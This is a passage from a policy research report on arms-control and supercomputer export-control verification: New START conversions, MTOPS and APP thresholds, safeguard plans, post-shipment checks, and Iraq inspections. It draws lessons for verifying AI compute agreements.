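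The State Department replied, in a statement carried by the Southeast Missourian, that the conversions were "in full compliance with its treaty obligations". The conversions were reversible, but New START did not require them to be permanent, and Russian inspectors could return as long as the treaty lasted to check that the changes were still in place. According to the Russian letter, Washington also offered a closer look at the plates sealing the submarine tubes and a cabinet-level written promise not to restore the bombers. Moscow called the offers a step in the right direction but not enough.

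Podvig at first thought Russia had a good case on the tubes. He took the right to confirm a conversion to mean that Russia had to agree the conversion worked, and a tube that could hold a missile again looked to him more like an empty launcher than a converted one. A reader then pointed him to the list of permitted procedures, which included removing the gas generator. He concluded that the argument was weaker than he had thought, but that Russia still had a point. The treaty required the converting side to demonstrate an ambiguous conversion, but it did not require the demonstration to convince the other side.

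The two governments also disagreed about four silos in which American crews train. New START counts a training launcher if it is "full-scale". Russia argued that this covered the silos, which the United States had reported as training launchers under START I. The United States argued that a replica that cannot launch a missile is not full-scale, whatever its size. Podvig largely agreed with the United States on this point. The dispute was over whether "full-scale" referred to a structure's size or its function, which the drafters had not made clear.

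### How easily the changes could be undone

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The U.S. State Department (2025) reports that Russia then stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required, including notices of conversions. Inspections had already stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic. The American argument had depended on inspections, because a reversible change is reassuring only while inspectors can return to check it.

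Before New START expired on February 5, 2026, Congress had authorized the Air Force to restore nuclear capability to the converted B-52Hs. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) cites an Air Force estimate of $4.5 million for about 30 aircraft, or about $150,000 each. An official in the B-52 program office called the work "relatively easy". Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, described the original conversion as "a hedge against future uncertainty". After the treaty expired, the Air Force said it was ready to make all 76 active B-52Hs nuclear-capable if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

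New START counted a nuclear-capable B-52H as one warhead, but each can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Restoring nuclear capability to the 30 active B-52Hs that had lost it would raise the fleet's maximum load from 920 missiles to 1,520, though Scappatura and Tanter put the current stock at only about 500 missiles.

This evidence supports the practical part of Russia's complaint because, although the conversions removed real equipment, they cost very little to undo. It does not show that the United States broke the treaty.

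### When a visible difference works

A difference can separate permitted from restricted machines if it affects the restricted mission, costs a lot to reverse and is visible to the other side. A change that meets only one or two of these conditions leaves the other side relying on trust. The table applies the conditions to the examples above and to making a submarine tube too short or too narrow to hold a missile, which New START allowed but the Navy did not do.

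| Change | Affects the nuclear mission? | Costly to reverse? | Visible to the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted stripe | No | No | Yes, by satellite |
| No fins on a converted B-52H | No | No | Yes, even in news photographs |
| No arming equipment in a B-52H | Yes | No | Partly, because inspectors see the gap but cannot test its effect |
| Trident tube without a gas generator, cover bolted | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, to inspectors |
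| Trident tube too small for any missile | Yes | Yes | Yes, to inspectors with a tape measure |

The owner must also be willing to accept the change. This is easiest when the restricted mission needs a large part that the permitted one does not, as when a bomber is converted into a tanker. The more parts the two missions share, the fewer there are to remove, and the B-52H used almost all the same parts for its conventional and nuclear missions.

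AI data centers have the same difficulty. Even today's specialized inference chips are not limited enough to rule out training, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Researchers disagree about how much arms control can teach AI regulators. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance with rules on large-scale training would be no harder than the verification states achieved for nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* takes a more doubtful view, because arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. That contrast is less sharp for the B-52H, because inspectors could see its arming electronics but not measure them.

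## Performance thresholds for exported supercomputers (1980s–2006)

A supercomputer looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or simulating a nuclear explosion, so the United States and its allies used speed to decide which machines to control. They reasoned that the most sensitive military work, such as designing nuclear weapons, required faster computers than ordinary buyers needed.

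During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export rules through a committee known as CoCom. Until the mid-1980s, the US Commerce Department had to approve nearly every computer sold to a communist country. This became impractical once factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the department dropped the requirement for models such as the IBM PC-XT. It then needed a boundary between ordinary computers and supercomputers.

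*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, describes the first attempts to set a performance threshold for supercomputer exports. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate exports of about ten named models. A new model came under the agreement if it exceeded 100 million FLOP/s. The governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer, set at 160 million FLOP/s, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s.

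These early controls worked fairly well, according to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). Supercomputers were large, few in number and dependent on long-term support from their makers, so a secret buyer would have had trouble getting one and keeping it running.

### Measuring speed in MTOPS

In 1990 CoCom adopted a measure for computers of every size, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). To calculate it, an exporter took the number of operations each processor could theoretically complete per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers, and combined the results for the whole machine. A million 64-bit FLOP/s came to roughly 1 MTOPS. A 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of a 64-bit one, so a processor that did two 32-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation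 received a third more credit for the 32-bit work. CTP also counted arithmetic on whole numbers, which limits in FLOP/s had ignored. It did not account for software and largely ignored how fast the processors exchanged data.

In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced their list of named supercomputer models with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Within two years, engineering workstations exceeded it. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a workstation company, soon after his election, an employee challenged him to raise the limit. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS in September 1993, but Japan would accept only 1,500, which became the American limit in February 1994.

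### Country tiers and a rising line

In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the single threshold with separate rules for four tiers of countries. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license. Exports to tier 2, which included much of Latin America and Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, where the administration saw a risk that buyers would use the machines for weapons. Exports there needed a license from 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian buyers. Sales to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, were practically forbidden.

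The tier 3 rule combined a performance threshold with an end-use test, and exporters had to judge for themselves which buyers were military. Computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces the later increases in the tier 3 threshold. In July 1999 the administration announced thresholds of 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian buyers. It dropped the distinction in 2000 and set a common threshold of 28,000 that August. The threshold rose to 85,000 in January 2001, and George W. Bush raised it to 190,000 in 2002. By then it had risen nearly a thousandfold in about 11 years, doubling about every 13 months.

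| Year | Line for sensitive destinations (MTOPS) | What ordinary computers could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | CoCom judged that computers available outside its members reached 26 |
| 1993 | 195 | Some engineering workstations exceeded 195 |
| 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | A good desktop reached about 200 in 1997; widely sold multiprocessor machines had reached 4,000 to 5,000 in 1995 |
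| 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | The Stanford study had forecast widely sold machines above 16,000 by the end of the decade |
| 2002 | 190,000 | One Itanium server processor reached 6,500 |
| 2004 | 190,000 | New desktops reached 6,000 to 12,000 |

In *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*, Diamond pointed out at the time that a typical 1997 desktop, with a 200-megahertz Pentium processor, ran at about the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991. By 2004, an ordinary desktop could exceed the 1996 performance limit for exports to civilian buyers in China.

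The government sometimes raised the threshold before the computers it cited were widely available. The Bush administration justified an increase to 190,000 MTOPS partly by predicting that servers with 32 Itanium processors would become common. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) concluded that the administration had not adequately justified the change. Only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a server, IT World Canada reported, and Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had not released one with more than 16 processors.

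### Finding room for a threshold

Goodman and his coauthors wanted to replace bargaining over the threshold with a method for setting it. They started from three premises: some important military problems require very fast computers, some hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can control the computers. If the premises hold, the threshold has a lower and an upper bound.

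The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that a hostile country can build or buy despite export controls. How hard a model is to police depends on its size, price and sales volume, on whether the maker sells it directly or through dealers, and on how easily a buyer can upgrade it. Owners of some multiprocessor machines could switch off the power, insert more processor boards and restart without the maker's knowledge. The study assumed that a model would be beyond control two years after it went on sale.

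To find the upper bound, the researchers asked engineers and military users how powerful a machine each job required. The upper bound is the lowest of these requirements above the lower bound. A threshold between the two keeps buyers from getting the machines needed for the restricted work, without controlling machines that anyone can buy.

For mid-1995, the study put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS. One group of military applications, including the development of underwater sound sensors, began at roughly 7,000, and another, including military weather prediction, began at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore allow very few military applications beyond those already possible at the lower bound. A threshold near 7,000 would stay workable for longer, because the researchers expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 in late 1996 or 1997.

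The government's threshold of 7,000 for civilian buyers fit this reasoning, but its threshold of 2,000 for military buyers was well below the speed that the study considered controllable. GAO found that officials could neither explain nor document how they had chosen the lower threshold.

Both bounds were hard to establish. GAO criticized the study for offering no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. The study also did not estimate what control would cost, and it gave only vague limits for its criteria. For example, it said that a model might become hard to track after anywhere from 200 to several thousand units had been sold.

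GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed over what "available" meant. GAO's companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), looked for foreign suppliers and found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from them without restrictions. American subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. The Commerce Department replied that counting foreign suppliers made little sense in a global market, because American machines spread through dealers and resale. The lower bound was at most 2,000 MTOPS under GAO's definition and at least twice that under the department's. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency observed that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

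The upper bound came from American practice because the researchers had too little information about how other countries used computers. They acknowledged that scientists with poor hardware sometimes develop better methods and so need less speed. The Energy Department examined nuclear programs in June 1998 and found that the value of a faster computer depended heavily on whether a country had good test data. India and Pakistan had just tested nuclear devices, and the department judged that they could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A country designing its first, simple bomb needed only personal computers.

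### What happens when the gap closes

The lower bound rises as computers improve, and the minimum speed for any particular job tends to fall as programmers find better methods, so the job eventually runs on a computer that anyone can buy. The designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, less than a sixth of the speed of a slow new desktop in 2004. The controls can remain viable only if new military applications that need the fastest machines keep appearing.

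No threshold is useful if every restricted job can be done on machines that anyone can buy. Suppose a restricted job needs 10,000 MTOPS and anyone can buy a 16,000 MTOPS machine. A threshold of 8,000 burdens exporters without stopping the job, and officials lose credibility by trying to enforce it. A threshold of 20,000 is easier to enforce but leaves machines that can do the job uncontrolled. Goodman and colleagues argued that in this situation the United States should seek its advantage by other means, such as getting new machines to its own engineers well before anyone else had them.

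The gap can also close from above if the fastest computers are merely large collections of parts that anyone can buy, because there is then no special component to control. The researchers foresaw this in 1995, as makers of large computers turned to the microprocessors developed for workstations. Clusters of ordinary machines were then poor substitutes for some jobs because their connections were slow. Processing sound from a proposed submarine detector, with several lines of sensors towed behind a ship, would need at least 120,000 MTOPS, and a machine with many separate processors would run the job at only about 10 percent efficiency. But they found that about two-thirds of the military research and development programs they examined could make do with clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers.

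Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker. They struggled to find applications that were extremely important, that hostile countries would pursue effectively, and that would suffer badly without a computer whose export could be controlled.

By 2001 several reviewers wanted to abandon MTOPS. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued that no single parameter measured a system's performance adequately, because users were linking computers together. Clinton had also come to favor ending the controls, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. Counting processors instead of using MTOPS would not settle disputes, because experts could not agree on what counted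 as one processor. Restricting the switches and cables that join computers would affect performance more directly, but most of this equipment was cheap and on sale in other countries.

### The formula of 2006

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) wrote in an April rule that CTP had been "unable to keep up with advances in computer architecture technology". CTP gave similar scores to off-the-shelf systems and to the special-order machines that mattered more for national security. Cheap processors had gained fast circuits for short numbers, mainly to handle sound and video, and these could make CTP overstate a system's ability to do scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

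The special-order machines that officials most wanted to control used vector processors, which apply a single instruction to a whole row of numbers. An ordinary, or scalar, processor of the time mostly worked on one number or a few at once. The new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed in December 2005, treats the two kinds differently. An exporter multiplies each processor's peak 64-bit speed, in trillions of FLOP/s, by a weight and adds up the results:

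APP = (0.9 × total speed of vector processors) + (0.3 × total speed of other processors)

The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The weights are rough estimates of how the two kinds of machine performed on a representative range of applications. Operations on short numbers do not count.

The new limit for tier 3 was 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion FLOP/s (0.75 ÷ 0.9), and a machine with other processors at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3). At a peak speed of 1 trillion FLOP/s, therefore, only the vector machine would need a license. The rule combined a threshold with officials' judgment about which designs were special. Officials chose a level that would exempt computers comparable to the clusters China had already built from commodity parts, while still covering the large proprietary machines used by the Defense and Energy departments.

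### GAO's objections

The 1997 law required a president who raised the limit to tell Congress whether foreign countries could supply computers between the old and new levels, what military uses those computers had, and how such uses would affect national security. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that Bush's report did not fully address any of these three questions.

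The agencies had collected a lot of data but kept no record of how they derived the 0.75 WT threshold from it, so outsiders could not check why they chose it over the other levels they had considered. They had relied on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers based on results the computers' owners report. GAO also noted that the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions since 2002. All but one could now go to countries such as China, India and Russia without a license or conditions, and the report to Congress had not discussed the effect of this change.

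The Commerce Department replied that the ranking's organizers could verify results, that exaggeration would damage a manufacturer's reputation, and that the Defense Department had found the figures consistent with its own tests. GAO answered that nobody had documented how many systems the Defense Department had compared, or whether any were in countries of concern. The Defense Department said a complete list of military uses was impractical because there were so many and computing changed so fast. It added that computers lasted only three to six years, so many of those exported were becoming obsolete. GAO objected that a machine too old for the US government might still be useful to another country's military.

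These objections do not show that 0.75 WT was the wrong level. But the government had based the threshold mostly on what the Stanford studies called the lower bound, and Congress could not tell how much restricted work would fall below the threshold.

### The formula and modern accelerators

Successive revisions kept the formula but raised the general limit for computers to 70 WT by 2021, about 93 times the 2006 level. An Nvidia H100 has a peak 64-bit speed of about 34 trillion FLOP/s, so one chip scores 10.2 WT with the weight of 0.3, or 30.6 WT with the weight of 0.9. Both scores are far above the 2006 limit but below the 2021 limit. A standard server with eight H100s scores at least 81.6 WT, which is above the 2021 limit.

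APP is still not a good measure for AI. It ignores half-precision speed, which matters much more than 64-bit speed for training models and is about 29 times as high on the H100. A chip with no 64-bit circuits would score zero, however well it trained models. Officials had good reason to leave out lower-precision operations in 2006, because they wanted to identify computers for scientific simulation.

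The AI chip rules that began in 2022 therefore use other measures, but *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, reports that a few general-purpose processors already meet those thresholds too. It predicts that the share will grow as manufacturing improves and chip designers respond to demand for AI.

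## Conditions on how exported supercomputers were used (1980s–2004)

Computers above a performance threshold needed an export license. American officials could refuse the sale or allow it with conditions on how the buyer used the computer. If they set conditions, the buyer usually signed a security safeguard plan, promising to run only approved work and to let outsiders check. These plans are the closest precedent for regulating AI data centers by purpose because they restricted the jobs run on general-purpose computers.

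### The standard plan

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a standard plan for buyers in tier 3 countries such as China and Russia. The version in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* dates from after April 2006, but most of its clauses also appear in regulations from 2001.

A buyer agreed to use the computer only for activities that BIS had approved. The plan also prohibited work on nuclear explosives, on rockets or drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, on chemical or biological weapons plants, and on nuclear fuel plants in countries outside the NPT, as well as any national security work that the exporting country's government had not authorized. The list of approved uses was stricter, because it excluded any job that appeared on neither list. An inspector who found an unexplained program therefore did not have to prove that it simulated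 a bomb, much as nuclear inspectors do not have to prove what became of missing plutonium.

The buyer could not resell the computer, or transfer it within the country, without written permission. The buyer also could not add processors or connect the machine to others if that would raise the total speed, because officials had assessed the risk of the sale at the original speed.

Remote use needed separate permission. The plan defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or run a program. Retrieving stored data or entering data into an approved program, as in a banking transaction, did not count. The same distinction could be useful for AI data centers. A customer who rents accelerators and loads their own code has computational access, while a person who types a question to a chatbot generally does not. The distinction is less clear if the chatbot writes and runs code for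 that person.

The computer had to run software that limited access, recorded who used the machine and protected those records. Security staff at the site monitored the system around the clock, approved each user and kept the usage logs for at least two years. Where necessary, they inspected programs and removed any that broke the conditions. The buyer normally supplied these staff, so it was the first to check its own compliance.

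American officials had the right to inspect the site at short notice. They could analyze any program on the machine, compare current and archived logs with the approved uses, and check that every user was acceptable. As of August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations' *Unique Application and Submission Requirements* still required exporters to submit a signed plan when applying to sell a high-performance computer to a tier 3 country.

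### The stricter options

For riskier sales, officials could choose from 36 conditions in the Export Administration Regulations' *Control Policy* of 2001. They could require security staff to check the usage logs daily and, if necessary, to stop a job midway and examine its output. They could also require the exporter to keep representatives at the site, or readily available, to guide the security staff and help write monthly reports. An independent consultant, approved by both governments and paid by the buyer, would audit the use of the computer every quarter.

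One group of conditions divided the computer's work into two modes. In development mode, users could write and change programs once staff had verified that the application fit the agreed use. In production mode, users had the machine's full resources but could not change any program. Before a program could run in production, the security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it fit the approved uses. The operating system recorded how each production job ran so that auditors could build a statistical profile of the program. Auditors would presumably have noticed if, for example, a weather program's profile suddenly changed.

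Only the exporter's representatives could see or change the operating system's source code, which made it harder for a buyer to falsify the records. A university or other buyer with many kinds of work had to form a panel with an expert from each department to review all requests to use the computer.

These conditions would have made it much easier to see how a computer was used, but they also called for a resident team, which was practical only when the machines were few and expensive.

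### A weather computer in Delhi

India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In a letter held by the National Security Archive, the American side later told India's prime minister that the agreement was a satisfactory basis for the export.

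India had asked for a Cray X-MP-24, which had two processors. In October 1987 it settled for a less powerful system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told the upper house of parliament that the model on offer, the X-MP-14, had identical processors but a lower capacity (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The United States had therefore limited the machine's speed as well as its use.

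The computer went to a weather forecasting center in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it stayed under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States blocked its use in space and nuclear research. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes an Indian newspaper story about scientists who tried to use it for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but had to leave without the calculations.

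Cray officials cited the story as evidence that the safeguards worked. The newspaper was complaining about American high-handedness and had no reason to praise the arrangement, so the story is fairly good evidence that open requests failed. It does not show whether security staff would have noticed weapons work disguised as meteorology. Selling to a weather center also helped, because it runs much the same programs every day, which makes an unfamiliar one easier to spot.

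Cray built another machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, which did many kinds of research. American officials argued for two years over how to prevent the machine's use in nuclear and missile work, and India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992. The $10 million computer stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test replacement parts. India had spent about the same sum developing its own Param computers, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers and came with no conditions on their use.

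Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, told Auerbach that the outcome vindicated the policy of making it hard for India to buy a Cray. A Cray executive said that the government had created a competitor, and that Cray's product was not superior enough to overcome India's anger at losing control over its use. Both could be right, since the policy delayed India but left the United States with no say over how India used its next computers.

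### A site that reviewers could not see into

In November 1994, American officials approved the export of a Cray supercomputer to a computing center that served Israel's universities. Critics objected that some of the universities' scientists did research useful for nuclear weapons. Cray and American officials replied that the security plan minimized the risk and that Cray's staff would have access to the computer, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*.

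Cray could not offer the same assurance for a secret site where Israel's Ministry of Defense wanted to install a machine rated at 2,625 MTOPS. A Cray official described the site as "a black hole". The machine was for coding and decoding secret messages, according to the Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, which relied mostly on unnamed officials. In October 1995 experts from five federal agencies voted against the sale because nobody could verify how Israel used the computer. Some officials feared it could help design nuclear weapons or long-range missiles.

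Officials reversed the decision late that year, although the site was as secret as before. Under a new export policy, computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer counted as supercomputers or needed a security plan, so the lack of access was no longer an obstacle. The experts never got an answer to their question about the computer's purpose. If a regulator tests purpose only above a size threshold, raising the threshold can end the inquiry without the regulator learning anything more about the site.

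### Sales without conditions

The 1996 rules left exporters to judge their buyers, and some computers reached weapons laboratories without a license, and so without a safeguard plan. According to GAO, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Investigators were also looking into another American manufacturer's sale to a second Russian weapons laboratory.

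In December 1996, a Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese scientific institute. The computer changed hands before delivery and went to the Changsha Science and Technology Institute in March 1997. The dealer said it had understood the Changsha institute to be a college. China's trade ministry at first denied that the institute had military ties. It later told the American embassy that the real buyer was a company connected to the military, that the statements about the computer's use were fictitious, and that the Changsha institute did not exist. Sun got the computer back in November 1997.

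GAO found that some manufacturers did not know who had their machines. One company submitted statements of use from its resellers instead of from the final users, and for several overseas sales it listed the computer's use as "resale". Company and government officials also told GAO that exporters lacked the information to distinguish civilian from military buyers in some tier 3 countries, especially China.

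Congress responded with a law that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Government agencies then had 10 days to object. Between February 1998 and March 1999 they reviewed 938 proposed sales, let 828 proceed without a license and required a license for 101, according to GAO. The remaining nine notices were incomplete. The department approved 16 of the 101 license applications. It denied six and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those sales.

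Nine of the proposed sales that needed a license were to buyers who had already received American supercomputers without one. GAO took this as a sign that the notices were exposing suspect buyers. The Commerce Department replied that the nine were only 2.6 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. Either way, officials could use intelligence that sellers did not have.

### Visits that inspectors could not make

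The same law required the Commerce Department to carry out a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to tier 3. GAO counted 390 such exports in the law's first year, of which officials had verified 104, or 27 percent.

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers verified | Main reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | Chinese restrictions prevented 187 checks |
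| Israel | 82 | 42 | 20 checks planned for the next year, 16 requests pending |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 11 requests pending |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 checks planned for the next year |
| 15 other countries | 55 | 20 | Mostly checks planned for the next year |

Outside China, officials had checked just over half the computers, and most of the others were on their schedule or awaiting action at an embassy or consulate. The low total was therefore largely due to a lack of access in China. China had refused checks on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, and 105 of its computers arrived before then. Another 82 arrived later but without the Chinese certificate of use that inspectors needed to arrange a visit. The Commerce Department did not require exporters to obtain this certificate until early 1999, so the United States was responsible for part of the delay.

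A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, which investigated China's acquisition of American military technology, called the terms of the 1998 arrangement "wholly inadequate". It found that China did not regard requests for checks as binding. A Chinese ministry would carry out each check, and American embassy staff could attend only by invitation. China would allow no check once a computer had been in the country for six months.

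The committee also judged that China was using high-performance computers in nuclear weapons work, though it acknowledged that little information was available on specific military uses. It could say that American computers might have been put to forbidden uses, but without inspections no one could establish how many had.

### What a visit could establish

Verification teams usually consisted of two agents, who spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries and had other duties there. Under their guidelines, they were to note the computer's serial number and any upgrade, find out who had remote access and why, and consider whether the computer's use matched its stated purpose. They also looked for signs of military ownership and for security that seemed too strict for a commercial site.

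The Commerce Department rated all 104 completed checks favorable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the license or license exemption. Another check, still incomplete, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Visits could therefore reveal that a machine had gone to the wrong buyer, as one had at Changsha.

The visits were much less useful for finding out what a computer was doing than for confirming that it was in the right place. In 1998, officials from the Energy Department's weapons laboratories told GAO that a computer's use was easy to conceal. They thought the visiting officials could not tell how a computer was being used, partly because the visitors had no computer-specific training.

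The safeguard plans gave officials stronger tools than a visit, but officials did not use them. Commerce officials said they might have reviewed usage logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring, and considered the exporter ultimately responsible for checking the safeguards. An exporter had the technical knowledge to check them, but also a commercial reason not to accuse a customer. Officials lacked the will to inspect more than they lacked access, since the buyers had signed plans that allowed outsiders to inspect.

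### GAO returns in 2004

A 2004 GAO report examined post-shipment checks for all dual-use goods, not only computers. GAO reviewed the records of 428 checks from fiscal years 2000 to 2002 in countries that American agencies suspected of spreading weapons or supporting terrorism. It also surveyed the 35 agents who had carried out recent checks, 26 of whom replied, and spoke with 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

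The Commerce Department had approved 7,680 licenses for those countries and had checked about 6 percent of them. Agents concentrated on technologies that would most help a weapons program and on countries where diversion seemed likely.

Officials rated 82 percent of the checks favorable, but in 62 of those, or more than one in six, no agent had seen the item. Agents made 104 of the 428 checks at the importer's office instead of the user's, and rated more than half of these favorable. In Russia, they gave a favorable rating to a company that had imported thermal cameras, although all but one of the cameras were elsewhere.

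About 99 percent of the licenses carried conditions, but only 5 of the 25 companies had a copy of theirs. Another 13 knew the conditions existed but had no copy. When asked for its license conditions, an Indian company produced the sales contract instead. Nine companies said that officials had neither asked about compliance nor tried to verify it.

More than three-quarters of the agents who replied had no training in fields such as electronics, telecommunications and information security, which together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. Yet about two-thirds said it was easy to assess compliance for digital computers. That seems at odds with what the weapons laboratories had told GAO, but the agents may have been thinking of conditions that are easy to see, such as a computer's location and owner. They may also have underestimated a task they had not learned to do.

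An unfavorable check had limited consequences. The Commerce Department put 53 companies on a watch list after 81 unfavorable checks worldwide, but a listed company could still get a license. Officials said no closed enforcement case had begun with a check. GAO recommended better training, routine checks on whether license conditions were met, and written notice of those conditions to users. The department generally agreed, but objected that GAO had overstated the checks' role in ensuring compliance.

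One case suggests that better preparation could achieve a lot. In February 2003 a team of government engineers spent a day learning about a type of chipmaking tool and how to tell whether a factory was using it as agreed. They then examined the exported equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied.

### Reading what a computer has done

More staff would have allowed more checks, and political pressure might have opened more Chinese sites, but inspectors would still have had to tell a forbidden calculation from ordinary ones. GAO reported in 1998 that inspectors could verify a computer's use by reviewing its internal data, but that this would be "costly and intrusive" and would require sophisticated analysis by experts. It did not estimate the cost. Officials were not reading the logs, so there is no evidence of how well the method would have worked.

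An inspector's expertise affects the chance of detecting forbidden jobs. Suppose that 1 percent of the jobs in a computer's logs were forbidden and an inspector examined 100 jobs at random. An inspector who could recognize every forbidden job would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^100). An inspector who could recognize only one in ten would have about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.999^100), and would have to examine 1,000 jobs to raise it to 63 percent.

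Inspectors in the 1990s also lacked a clear description of what to look for. GAO found in its companion report that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not identified how particular countries might use these computers for military work, or at what speeds.

Some engineers hoped to reduce the need for human judgment. By 1994 American developers were working on an operating system that would run only approved programs and a recorder that would store a computer's activity permanently, like an aircraft's black box. They were also developing software to search logs for suspicious activity and an operating system that would stop working unless the manufacturer updated it on schedule. Nobody had shown that these tools were cheap, sensitive and hard to defeat, and experts doubted that buyers would adopt them widely. Current proposals for checking AI data centers revive several of these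 ideas.

A computer that runs only approved programs would have suited weather centers, banks and carmakers, which use much the same software from day to day. AI developers are harder to restrict in this way because they revise their code constantly. Also, two training runs may use the same program and differ only in their data and length, so approving the program would not settle whether each run was permitted.

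## Iraq's undeclared sites and the controls that followed (1990–1997)

American officials rarely used the access that supercomputer buyers had promised them. Inspectors in Iraq had far stronger access rights and used them heavily, but still took four years to establish what one factory was for.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program and its missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

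### What the existing rules had missed

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and before the war the IAEA regularly checked the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq was secretly doing weapons research in other buildings there. The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), an expert panel's report, summarizes what the IAEA later pieced together. The program ran from making and buying natural uranium compounds, through enrichment, to weapon design. It was well funded, but the IAEA found no sign that it had produced a bomb. Inspectors had missed the program because they went only to the places Iraq had declared.

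The machines, by contrast, escaped control because the trigger lists left out general industrial equipment, which makes up much of what a weapons program needs. A flow-forming machine, for example, squeezes a spinning metal blank into a thin-walled tube, which could be a rocket casing, a centrifuge rotor or an ordinary machine part. The IAEA and UNSCOM both monitored Iraq's flow-forming machines, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995). Iraq's missile engineers had also bought precision machine tools and components from several suppliers while copying the Soviet Scud.

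Biological work had the least oversight. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and Iraq signed it in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991.

### Al Hakam's two histories

In March 1988 Iraq chose a site about 60 km southwest of Baghdad for a factory to make biological weapons agents. It needed fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes in a nutrient broth, and found most of them within the country. A veterinary laboratory had acquired a production line in 1983 to make an animal vaccine. Late in 1988 engineers moved the line to the new site, Al Hakam, and added pipes, instruments and a tank for controlling acidity. *The Biological Weapons Programme*, a history by UNMOVIC, the UN body that succeeded UNSCOM, notes that the laboratory's director knew the equipment was leaving but not where it went.

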